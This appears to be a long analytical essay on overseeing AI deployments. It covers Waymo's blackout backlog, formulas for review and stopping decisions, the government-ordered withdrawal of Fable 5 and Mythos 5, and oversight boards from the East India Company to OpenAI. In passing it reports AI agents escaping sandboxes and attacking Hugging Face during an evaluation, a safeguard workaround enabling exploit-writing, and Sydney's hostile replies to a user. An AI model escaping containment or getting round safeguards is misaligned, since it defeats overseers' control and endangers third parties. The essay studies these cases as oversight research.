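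Waymo (2026) reported to a California regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11pm. Requests began to rise far above normal at about 5pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all were at dark signals. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

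Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department recalled problems almost immediately. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo's executives directly and reached them almost at once.

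The events fit the arithmetic, since one cause produced a surge across the fleet and the backlog built up within an hour. A fuller check would need figures that Waymo has not published. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, but only for February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo and six other companies did not tell Senator Ed Markey how often remote staff step in. Without that rate, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the staff could absorb.

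A late answer from Waymo's remote staff has the same effect as a refusal because the car doesn't move while it waits, even though Waymo describes the staff as advising the car, not controlling it. The slow monitors in Punjab could hold up procurement officers in the same way.

Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law group at Stanford University, pointed out that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as independent. A centre should be able to see how one branch affects the others, but a reviewer who handles one request at a time may see no more than the branch does.

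Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need confirmation less often, and staff get an automatic alert when requests about dead signals jump. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to the size of its fleet. The change moves some authority from the remote staff to the cars. This makes a backlog less likely but leaves nobody to catch a car's mistake at a junction with dead signals.

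### How to use scarce review

A centre that can't review everything has to choose what to review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a rule for this. Let σ be the share of an AI system's answers, on one kind of task, that are right before anyone corrects them. The rule sets how much of that work the system should do under supervision, in proportion to

σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The result peaks at 0.32 when the system gets a task right 75 per cent of the time. It is 0.08 when the system is right 20 per cent of the time, and 0.10 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. Azevedo reasons that reviewers end up redoing most of the work when it is very weak and rarely find an error when it is very strong.

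The rule treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a system decides which reports of a gas smell need an emergency visit, and is right 99 per cent of the time. The rule would give it less than a third of the weight it gives a system that is right 75 per cent of the time about carpet stains. A centre would have to adjust the rule for the severity of errors before using it. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations, so its performance in real organisations is uncertain.

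A more practical result is the minimum amount of review. If reviewers check a share k of the answers and catch a share c of the errors they see, the share of right answers after review is

σ + (1 − σ) × c × k

In one of Azevedo's examples, the system is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors. To reach a target of 80 per cent accuracy, the reviewers have to check about 85 per cent of the answers. Even if they checked everything, accuracy would reach only 84 per cent, so a target of 90 per cent would be impossible. When a target is out of reach, Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the centre has a better system or better reviewers, or has split the task into easier parts.

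The formula also shows how many more wrong decisions get through if branches can act without waiting during a surge. Suppose the company with 200 branches uses a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and its reviewers again catch 65 per cent of errors. On a normal day they check all 100 requests an hour, and between three and four wrong decisions get through. During the storm they can check only 12 per cent of 1,000 requests an hour, and about 92 wrong decisions get through. Making branches wait would avoid almost all of those errors, but most customers would get no answer that day. That delay may be acceptable for a refused claim, but not for a family whose house is flooded.

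Review can also make a system look better than it is, which Azevedo calls masking. A system that is right two-thirds of the time will appear right 90 per cent of the time if reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors. If head office sees those results, concludes that Lisbon no longer needs reviewers and moves them elsewhere, a third of Lisbon's decisions will be wrong. To avoid this, head office should record the system's answers before anyone corrects them, and judge the system by those.

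### Keeping the major decisions

Many organisations sort decisions by importance. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that companies can leave routine work to AI agents and keep major decisions for people, as they do with employees. Each agent would work in a sealed-off environment containing only the files it needs, and people would review its finished proposals instead of approving every step. When the author tried approving each step of a coding agent's work, the requests were frequent and often hard to understand, so the author started giving the agent blanket permission for many commands.

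The Understanding AI article replied to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warned that competition would wear away such limits. They argued that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and armed forces may have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals that do. The article answers that industries such as finance and health care already accept slow reviews, because a serious mistake would hurt them more than speed would help them. It adds that a week spent reviewing an AI's plans for a factory matters little, because the factory takes months or years to build.

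This answer is convincing for factories but less so for home insurance. A model can settle a claim as soon as the documents arrive, and an insurer that takes two days may lose customers to one that takes two minutes. Limits can also weaken without competition. The article's author stopped checking commands because it was annoying, and Waymo relaxed its checks as its fleet grew. Sealed-off environments have also proved less secure than the article suggests, since OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

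Deciding what counts as major is also difficult. Few people would have called the Lisbon manager's one-line instruction about photographs major, yet for 59 days it decided every claim submitted without photographs. Head office could classify decisions by how many cases they affect as well as by the money at stake in each. A clerk could then refuse one small claim without approval, but nobody at the branch could change the instructions for all claims.

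### Four ways to stop a deployment

Once the centre has decided to act, the rest of the oversight delay depends on how it can stop the system. The bluntest method is *cutting access*. If a branch reaches the model through servers the centre controls, the centre can disable the branch's account within minutes. This also stops all the branch's useful work with the model, so Lisbon would need enough staff to process claims by hand.

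*Rolling back* means returning to an earlier version. It suits a fault that arrived with an update, because the branches can keep working on the earlier version. The centre must have kept that version and know that it still works with the branches' current data and instructions. A rollback doesn't reverse decisions the new version has already made, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. Understanding AI describes how software companies limit the damage by releasing changes gradually, perhaps to 1 per cent of users at first. If the insurer in the earlier example had sent its faulty update to one office before the other 39, there would have been 224 wrong decisions instead of 8,960.

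*Restricting a function* turns off one use of a system and leaves the rest running. In May 2026, after several of its cars had driven into construction zones, Waymo stopped freeway rides but kept serving ordinary streets. This works only if the centre knows which function is at fault and can turn it off separately.

Recalling a fleet is often less drastic than it sounds. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes a June recall in which Waymo fixed the fault with new software and the cars stayed on the road. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area before the recall. According to the recall notice, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

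Waymo's changes did not solve the problem. The company resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Later, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It filed two more recalls later that month. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still developing a remedy for cars that enter closed freeway lanes.

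During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had to bring cars back to its depots. It directed them to pull over and returned them in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. A robotaxi that stops in a junction can block a fire engine, so a centre has to plan where and how its systems will stop as well as when.

It also has to decide how much evidence it needs. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm if a real fault continues, and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, or

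p > S / (S + H)

If leaving a faulty deployment running would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, a just over 1 per cent chance of a fault is enough to justify stopping it. The fault has to be more likely than not if the two harms are equal.

A large H is a good reason to let branches stop a system without asking, because they often see trouble first and a needless stop at one office does relatively little harm. Restarting is different, because someone must first check that the fault is gone and that other branches don't have it. The centre could keep the decision to restart, or give it to an oversight board with power to block a release. California has kept that decision for the state, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

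San Francisco's officials had no authority to stop Waymo's cars during the power cut, because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. They could see the blocked streets, but they had to phone the company and wait.

### When the branch can carry on anyway

The centre can stop a branch's AI system only if it controls something the branch needs. A branch that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it after the developer closes the branch's account. The developer can withhold updates or sue for breach of the licence, but it can't switch off the model. The insurer's head office has more options with its Lisbon office, because it owns the computers there and employs the manager.

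A centre can also supply software that stops unless the centre renews its licence every few days. The branch then can't keep running a forbidden system by ignoring the centre's messages. But someone with enough skill and access could remove the check, and a broken internet connection could shut down a system that was working properly.

Switching supplier is usually easier than running a model locally. If a developer cuts off Lisbon's access, the manager may be able to connect another company's model the same afternoon. Claims would then pass through a system that head office has never tested and that isn't on any register. Head office can prevent this by controlling access to the claims database, since any replacement model needs the claims. Its order should also forbid automated refusals as well as the specific model, because otherwise Lisbon could automate them with another one.

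A developer has much less control over an independent customer, which can move its work elsewhere, as Israeli defence units reportedly did with part of their Microsoft work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a single letter to get Anthropic's most powerful models withdrawn. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that could have let users find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

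According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21pm Eastern time. The company could not single out foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

The government claimed the formal authority to stop the models, but Anthropic had the technical means to do so. Lawyers questioned that authority. Mayer Brown points out that three earlier opinions from the department said remote access to cloud software is not an export, provided no technology or source code changes hands. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and criticised the government for not publishing the order or its reasons.

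Other agencies did not review the order beforehand. The official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping it probably saved time, which could matter a great deal if the danger was as serious as officials believed. But another agency might have asked whether Anthropic could tell its foreign users from its American ones.

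Restoring access took much longer than cutting it off. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, including US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained off. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

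It is hard to judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If so, an attacker could have switched supplier as easily as the Lisbon manager. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government had not published the evidence that might have shown otherwise. The disruption to the trusted partners would have been easier to avoid. If the department and Anthropic had agreed on a list of essential users in advance, those users might not have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

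## Separate oversight boards

An *oversight board* is a body outside the line of management that examines deployments or decisions about them. It can provide the kind of outside review that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lacked. Some boards judge a decision before it takes effect, for example by approving a new model, and others hear appeals afterwards.

A centre usually sets up a separate oversight board because its own managers have a stake in the result, as the Lisbon manager and the executive who bought the AI model do at the insurer. Board members who took no part in the managers' decisions can admit an error more easily. They can also ask for the original documents, which directors normally see only in summary. A board may also reassure customers and regulators, so a company has some reason to create one that looks independent but can do very little.

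Five questions help to show what a board can do:

1. Who appoints its members and pays them?
2. What can it see?
3. What can it block?
4. Who can override it?
5. How does it learn that someone has bypassed it?

Suppose the insurer's oversight board must approve every new version of the claims model. If the head of claims appoints the members, they may hesitate to refuse. If they see only a slide presentation, they will judge the presentation rather than the model. Their veto covers new versions but not local instructions, so they would never have reviewed the Lisbon instruction about photographs. If the chief executive can overrule them in private, nobody else will know that they objected.

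The fifth question is easy to overlook. Suppose the forty offices make 100 risky changes a year and submit 80 of them to the board, which stops 60 per cent of those, or 48. Reviewing more carefully and stopping 75 per cent would raise the total to 60, but so would finding the 20 missing changes and stopping the same 60 per cent of them. The board would probably stop more than 60 per cent of the missing changes, because an office has most reason to hide the changes it expects the board to refuse.

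### The Board of Control

In 1784 the British government set up a board to oversee the East India Company, and kept it until 1858. Parliament had already tried weaker measures. From 1773 the company had to show ministers the letters it received from India on non-commercial matters, and from 1781 its administrative letters to India as well. Foster (1917), in *The India Board (1784-1858)*, describes the board, mainly from its own records.

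The Board of Control at first had up to six members, all privy councillors (formal advisers to the Crown), including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state. The King could remove any of them at will. Members could read all the East India Company's papers, and the company needed the board's approval to send dispatches (formal letters of instructions) to India, unless they dealt only with commerce.

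An ordinary dispatch went through six steps:

1. The company's officials in London wrote a draft, and the chairman of the directors approved it.
2. They sent it unofficially to the board with the supporting papers. At this stage it was a "Previous Communication".
3. The board's officials examined it, and the president or another member returned it with any changes.
4. The chairman decided which changes to accept, and the directors approved a formal draft.
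5. The board received the formal draft and had 14 days to return it, with written reasons for any alteration.
6. The directors signed the final version and sent it to India in the company's name, even if they disagreed with it.

The law of 1784 did not provide for the unofficial exchange in steps 2 and 3. Officials invented it because the legal deadline of 14 days was too short when several long drafts arrived together. The exchange had no time limit, so the deadline restricted only the last part of the review. Parliament extended the deadline to two months in 1813, but officials found the exchange so convenient that they kept it until the board closed.

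The company's secretary told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that more than half of the Previous Communications came back unaltered, and that many changes to the rest were little more than changes of wording. The board altered at most 5 per cent of the formal drafts, but counting only those changes would understate its influence, because it had usually settled its objections by then. A modern board that has never refused a release could be misjudged in the same way. Its members may approve everything, or staff may withdraw or fix weak proposals after an informal conversation. Records of the informal stage would show which, but most of the Board of Control's are gone, apparently destroyed in 1867.

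The board could also write orders itself in urgent cases, or if the company failed to produce a draft. It could send these orders to a Secret Committee of three directors, who had to forward them. According to the National Archives, the board drafted most secret dispatches from 1784 onwards. The other directors might therefore not know about an order sent in their company's name.

The directors kept control of commerce and appointed and dismissed the company's officials. From 1793 they had a formal right to ask the board to reconsider. They could also challenge its powers before the King in Council. For eight years they refused to sign a dispatch settling the claims of a Major Hart, who had supplied rice to the army, because they considered the terms exorbitant. They gave in only in 1816, after the Privy Council ruled against them and a court ordered them to sign. Chandra, in a thesis on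 relations between the two bodies, calls the case a landmark. In 1832 the directors tried to withdraw a draft that the board had altered, arguing that its subject lay outside the board's powers. The judges replied that the directors had accepted the board's authority over the draft by submitting it.

The board's finances were less satisfactory. From 1793 its members and staff drew their pay from Indian revenues. Henry Dundas, who ran the board in practice for nearly seventeen years, received a pension of £2,000 a year from the company in gratitude for helping to prolong its monopoly. After he died, the company gave his executors £20,000 towards his debts. A supervisor who can expect a pension from the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though these gifts may not have changed any decision.

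The Board of Control also gradually stopped working as a board. Its recorded meetings ended without explanation in June 1816, soon after George Canning became president. From 1841 each new royal commission named only the president. Important documents still needed a second signature, which a junior clerk collected, usually from the Lord Privy Seal. The government could still check the company, but the president no longer had colleagues who examined the papers and might object.

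### Governors with two masters

A governor in India worked for the directors, who could dismiss him, and for the board, which could rewrite his orders. Economists call this the *multiple-principal problem*, in which one agent acts for two or more principals who may want different things. The agent can play one principal off against another, or obey whichever order suits him. The principals may also duplicate each other's checks, or each may neglect them because it assumes the other is doing them.

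Two supervisors can catch fewer faults than one if each relaxes because the other is there. Suppose a supervisor working alone catches 80 per cent of faults. If a second joins and each then catches only half, and they miss faults independently, together they catch 75 per cent.

Because powers in London were divided, the board could make the company praise a man whom the directors disapproved of, but could not save him from dismissal. When the directors recalled Lord William Bentinck, the governor of Madras, the board softened their criticism of him somewhat, according to Foster. In 1832 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the board had turned the criticism into praise and left the order for his recall at the end, but a later witness corrected the story.

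Bentinck still lost his post, and so did the much more senior Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general, whom the directors recalled in 1844 against the wishes of the ministers who had supported him. Ellenborough had been president of the Board of Control three times, so he knew the ministers well. Other governors benefited from the division between directors and ministers. Lord Wellesley, a former member of the board, became governor-general in 1798 and fought expensive wars that many directors opposed, with ministers' backing for much of his term. Distance made divided authority harder to manage, because a governor who was unsure whether the directors or the ministers would prevail might wait a year to find out.

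Open disputes were rare, however. The board's assistant secretary told the committee of 1832 that there had been "very few indeed" over the two bodies' powers. He had an interest in saying so, but Foster also knew of only two that the directors had pursued as far as they could. Disputes were rare perhaps partly because both bodies had to agree on a single letter before it sailed, so their disagreements mostly stayed in London.

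A modern centre could copy that arrangement. If the insurer's head of claims tells the Lisbon manager to settle claims faster while the insurer's oversight board says to review more of them, the manager can choose which instruction to follow, and may pass the conflict on to the AI system. Head office should resolve the conflict and send one instruction.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test in India

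Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review new AI models, and Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in 2022. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and uses its models in products such as the Bing search engine. It therefore deployed the models and was also a partner in the board that was supposed to review their deployment.

In a statement prepared for a British government summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies had set up the processes of this Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of deliberate attacks on the model and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Part of the board's job was to discover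 what a model could do. Microsoft also reviewed each finished product on its own. It said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The first public sign of trouble with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney was a complaint on the company's support forum. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote that Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, it allegedly replied, "You cannot report me to anyone." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the exchange was genuine but found it similar to later ones. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who publicised the complaint, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. Twelve weeks after the complaint, the New York Times published a conversation in which the new Bing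 told a columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its account of the Indian test. As Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, left a board meeting, an employee asked her if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released a model there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

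Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds, from the same investigation, that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about the plan beforehand, even though the directors did not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the Deployment Safety Board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

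OpenAI's directors also received a misleading account of what the oversight board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the oversight board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors had relied on Altman to tell them about the oversight of the company he ran, so they had no separate warning when his account was wrong.

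Accounts differ about which model Microsoft tested. The New Yorker calls it an early version of ChatGPT, while the summary of Hagey's book and Madhyamam Online both say it was GPT-4. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had been testing in India since late 2020. These accounts could all be partly true, since Microsoft may have changed the model behind the feature during those two years. The November 2022 complaint does not show which version Gupta was using.

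Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam Online dates this reversal to after the New Yorker's article, which is doubtful because Microsoft may have corrected itself in 2024, soon after the denial. Either way, Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence that the model was GPT-4. The evidence about what Altman told the directors comes mostly from former directors and employees, some of whom had fallen out with him. After a law firm's review in March 2024, OpenAI said that the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had not acted out of concern about product safety.

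A later dispute about the same board came up in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who had sued the company for becoming a profit-making business. In recorded testimony played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked if she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, so this was not the model in the Indian test.

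Murati criticised Altman, but she had wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, Khaleej Times reports in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). It also reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for another of Musk's companies, said the directors had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling them. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict does not settle who told the truth about the safety board.

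The Deployment Safety Board's main weakness in India seems to have been that Microsoft could release a model to users without the board's approval. A release system that could not start a new model until a board member entered an approval code would have helped, but Microsoft would have had to accept this lock on its own servers. A simpler check would be for someone outside both product teams to compare the models in use with the list of approvals every week. OpenAI's directors could also have asked the safety board for its decisions without going through Altman.

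### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which published its first rulings in January 2021, hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta uses automated systems to remove many posts, so some of the appeals concern decisions that software made. The board doesn't approve AI models.

Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board and worked with them to pick the first members. The board now chooses its own new members, and trustees formally appoint them. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it agreed to give $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore cannot stop a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decide how much to give the trust in future.

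Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a single post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's advice on its rules, but must respond publicly within 60 days. In a 2023 case, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did so. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused.

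In 2022 the board received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 rulings on individual cases, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It has since sped up, partly by issuing short rulings when Meta admits a mistake. By the end of 2025 it had decided around 200 cases and made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had at least partly carried out, or was working on, about three-quarters of the recommendations. This measure is fairly generous because it includes unfinished work and counts small changes the same as large ones.

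A small number of rulings can't correct many errors directly, but one case can expose a fault that affects many others. In late 2023 Meta's Oversight Board examined the removal of a video showing the aftermath of a strike at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. An automated system had removed the video, and Meta had rejected the user's appeal without human review. The board learned that Meta had lowered the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts. The board could rule on the video, which Meta had by then restored, but it could only advise on the threshold.

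The board depends on Meta for most of its knowledge of the company's systems. In 2021 Facebook, as Meta was then called, told the board that a programme giving prominent users extra review applied to only a small number of decisions. Documents leaked to the Wall Street Journal showed that it covered millions of users. The board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Users can appeal when their posts disappear, but nobody outside Meta would have known to appeal against a secret programme.

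### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee receives briefings on the safety tests for major models and can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

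The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping the committee when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board. According to the New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi, every other foundation director sits on the company's board, so the remaining committee members also help to run the business they are checking. The agreement with the attorneys general partly addresses this by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

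The committee's use of its powers is hard to judge. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its proceedings were confidential and would not say whether it had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one. The power to stop a release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so a committee that reviewed models only when they were ready for release would have had no chance to prevent it. The committee's remit also covers OpenAI's safety practices in general, but supervising experiments requires much more frequent information than approving a few releases a year.

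### The four boards compared

| | Board of Control | Deployment Safety Board | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The Crown appointed it; Indian revenues paid for it from 1793 | Microsoft and OpenAI | The board and its trustees choose members; Meta pays through a trust | Members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation |
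| What can it see? | All the company's papers | Test results and other documents that the companies' staff prepare | Case files and answers from Meta | Briefings on safety tests and practices |
| What can it block? | Any non-commercial order to India | Releases above agreed levels of capability, according to press reports | Meta's decision on a single post, but not its rules | The release of a model |
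| Who can override it? | The King in Council, on disputes about its powers | Unclear; Microsoft reportedly went ahead without approval | Nobody on a single post, unless the law forbids the remedy; Meta on policy | Unclear from the published terms |
| How does it learn of a bypass? | From the company's papers | In 2022, reportedly from accounts of Bing's strange behaviour | From users' appeals, Meta's answers and the press | Mainly from OpenAI's own staff |

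The Board of Control had the broadest powers of the four, and the law let it read everything. But it could learn that a governor had disobeyed only months later, often from papers that the governor and his colleagues had written. Of the three modern boards, Meta's has the best protection against losing its funding, but it cannot stop a change to the rules. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but three of its members also sit on the company's board. AI governance boards inside US federal agencies face similar questions.

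### Delay and blurred responsibility

A board adds to J, the judgement part of the oversight delay. The extra time is worthwhile if

p × c × H > d × W

Here p is the chance that a proposed change has a serious fault everyone else has missed, c is the chance the board catches it, and H is the harm the fault would do. The number of days the review takes is d, and W is the harm each day of waiting does.

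The insurer's faulty update led to 8,960 wrong decisions. If one update in fifty has a fault as bad as that, and a board would catch half of them, reviewing every update would prevent about 90 wrong decisions per update on average. But if each update also corrects an existing weakness that causes 20 wrong decisions a day, the delay from a two-week review allows 280 wrong decisions and does more harm than good. A two-day review is still worthwhile because the delay allows only 40.

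A two-week review can matter a great deal to an AI company that needs to repair a fault the same day, more than it did to the East India Company, whose letters spent months at sea. The company should therefore need the board's approval only for new releases and restarts, not for stops or rollbacks, and the board should have to answer by a fixed date. The Board of Control's 14-day limit did not include informal discussion beforehand, so the centre should count that time as part of the delay.

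Some decisions take longer because they are hard. Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, and its Oversight Board ruled in May. The board upheld the suspension but told Meta to replace the indefinite penalty with a defined one. Four months is too long to leave a dangerous post online, but it is less of a problem when the board is deciding how to treat political leaders, because the rule will apply to many later cases.

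The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. If a board approves a bad release, managers can blame the board, and the board can blame the documents that managers gave it. The Board of Control made this worse by sending out its orders over the directors' signatures, so an official in Calcutta could not tell whether the board or the directors had wanted an order. Sir John Hobhouse, the board's president when the First Afghan War began in 1838, later told a parliamentary committee that the war had been his own doing and that the directors had known nothing of it. Most of the money for the war came from Indian revenues.

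But responsibility can also be unclear without a board. Danske Bank's executives received years of warnings about Estonia, yet it was still difficult to establish who should have acted on them. A board that must give a yes or no in writing, with reasons, at least leaves a record of what it knew. The Board of Control left such a record when it gave written reasons for altering formal drafts, but it recorded much less about its unofficial changes.

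The insurer could reduce the confusion by making the oversight board responsible for the quality of its review and keeping the head of claims responsible for the release. If an approved update later misreads thousands of policies, the head of claims would have to explain why it went to all forty offices at once, and the board would have to show what it read before approving the update.

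## Oversight when the branches belong to different organisations

The insurer can make its head of claims answer for forty offices because it owns them all. An independent broker that licenses the claims tool hires its own staff, writes its own bonus scheme and also sells other insurers' policies. If the broker's staff add a faulty instruction, the insurer's head office can't delete it or dismiss anyone.

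Head office depends instead on what it arranged beforehand. A contract can let it inspect the broker's records, require notice of changes and end the licence after a serious breach. But the insurer may have only the rights written into the contract, so it has to foresee problems that it could handle in Lisbon as they arose. A law binds the broker whether or not it agrees, but only a state can make one, and enforcing it abroad is difficult. Under a shared agreement, several organisations accept common rules, which somebody other than the insurer may administer.

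The penalties change too, because V in the incentive condition was the value of keeping the manager's job, and for a broker it is the value of keeping the insurer's business. A broker that earns a tenth of its income from the insurer has much less to lose than one that earns nine-tenths. If the broker also brings in a third of the insurer's Portuguese customers, it may doubt that head office would end the contract.

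### The many-hands problem

When several organisations contribute to one AI deployment, responsibility, control and knowledge can be so divided that no organisation has a complete view of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the *many-hands problem* and argue that AI agents make it worse because they combine a model, outside tools and local settings.

Suppose the broker's system looks up repair prices with an outside service, which starts listing them without Portugal's 23 per cent value-added tax. A repair that costs €1,230 is now listed at €1,000, so the system pays €230 too little. The model's developer finds that the model read the price correctly, and the price service finds that it sent the correct pre-tax price. The broker sees payments fall by nearly a fifth and may conclude that repairs have become cheaper.

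The EU's AI Act deals with this by giving each role its own duties. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it for companies that build on it. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it, and tell deployers how. Gardhouse and colleagues find two gaps in these duties. Developers don't have to disclose enough about their models for system providers to fulfil their own oversight duties. Deployers have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent staff, but the act doesn't clearly require them to set up complex oversight measures, so a provider could design a good emergency stop that no deployer connects.

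The price service may have no duties under the act. Makers of the tools that agents use often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the act mostly leaves their duties to contracts. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI, may publish voluntary standard terms for such contracts.

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already supply under the act. The Commission has also opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the models' developers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Both measures could help when somebody already suspects a problem, but they would not have revealed the change in the repair prices, because nobody had to record it.

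### Contracts in pairs or one common scheme

The insurer can supervise thirty brokers through thirty contracts. But if the brokers' systems start passing claims to one another, those contracts may give one broker no rights against another. For every pair among n organisations to have its own agreement, they need

n × (n − 1) / 2

agreements. Thirty organisations would need 435, compared with thirty memberships of one common scheme. A newcomer would have to sign thirty contracts, or join once.

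The formula gives the maximum number of contracts, but most organisations don't deal with all the others. If each of the thirty deals with only four, 60 contracts are enough, and each pair can choose terms that suit it. The bigger weakness of separate contracts is that if a mistake passes from one broker to a second and then to a third, the third may have no right to see the first one's records. A common scheme can give every member that right.

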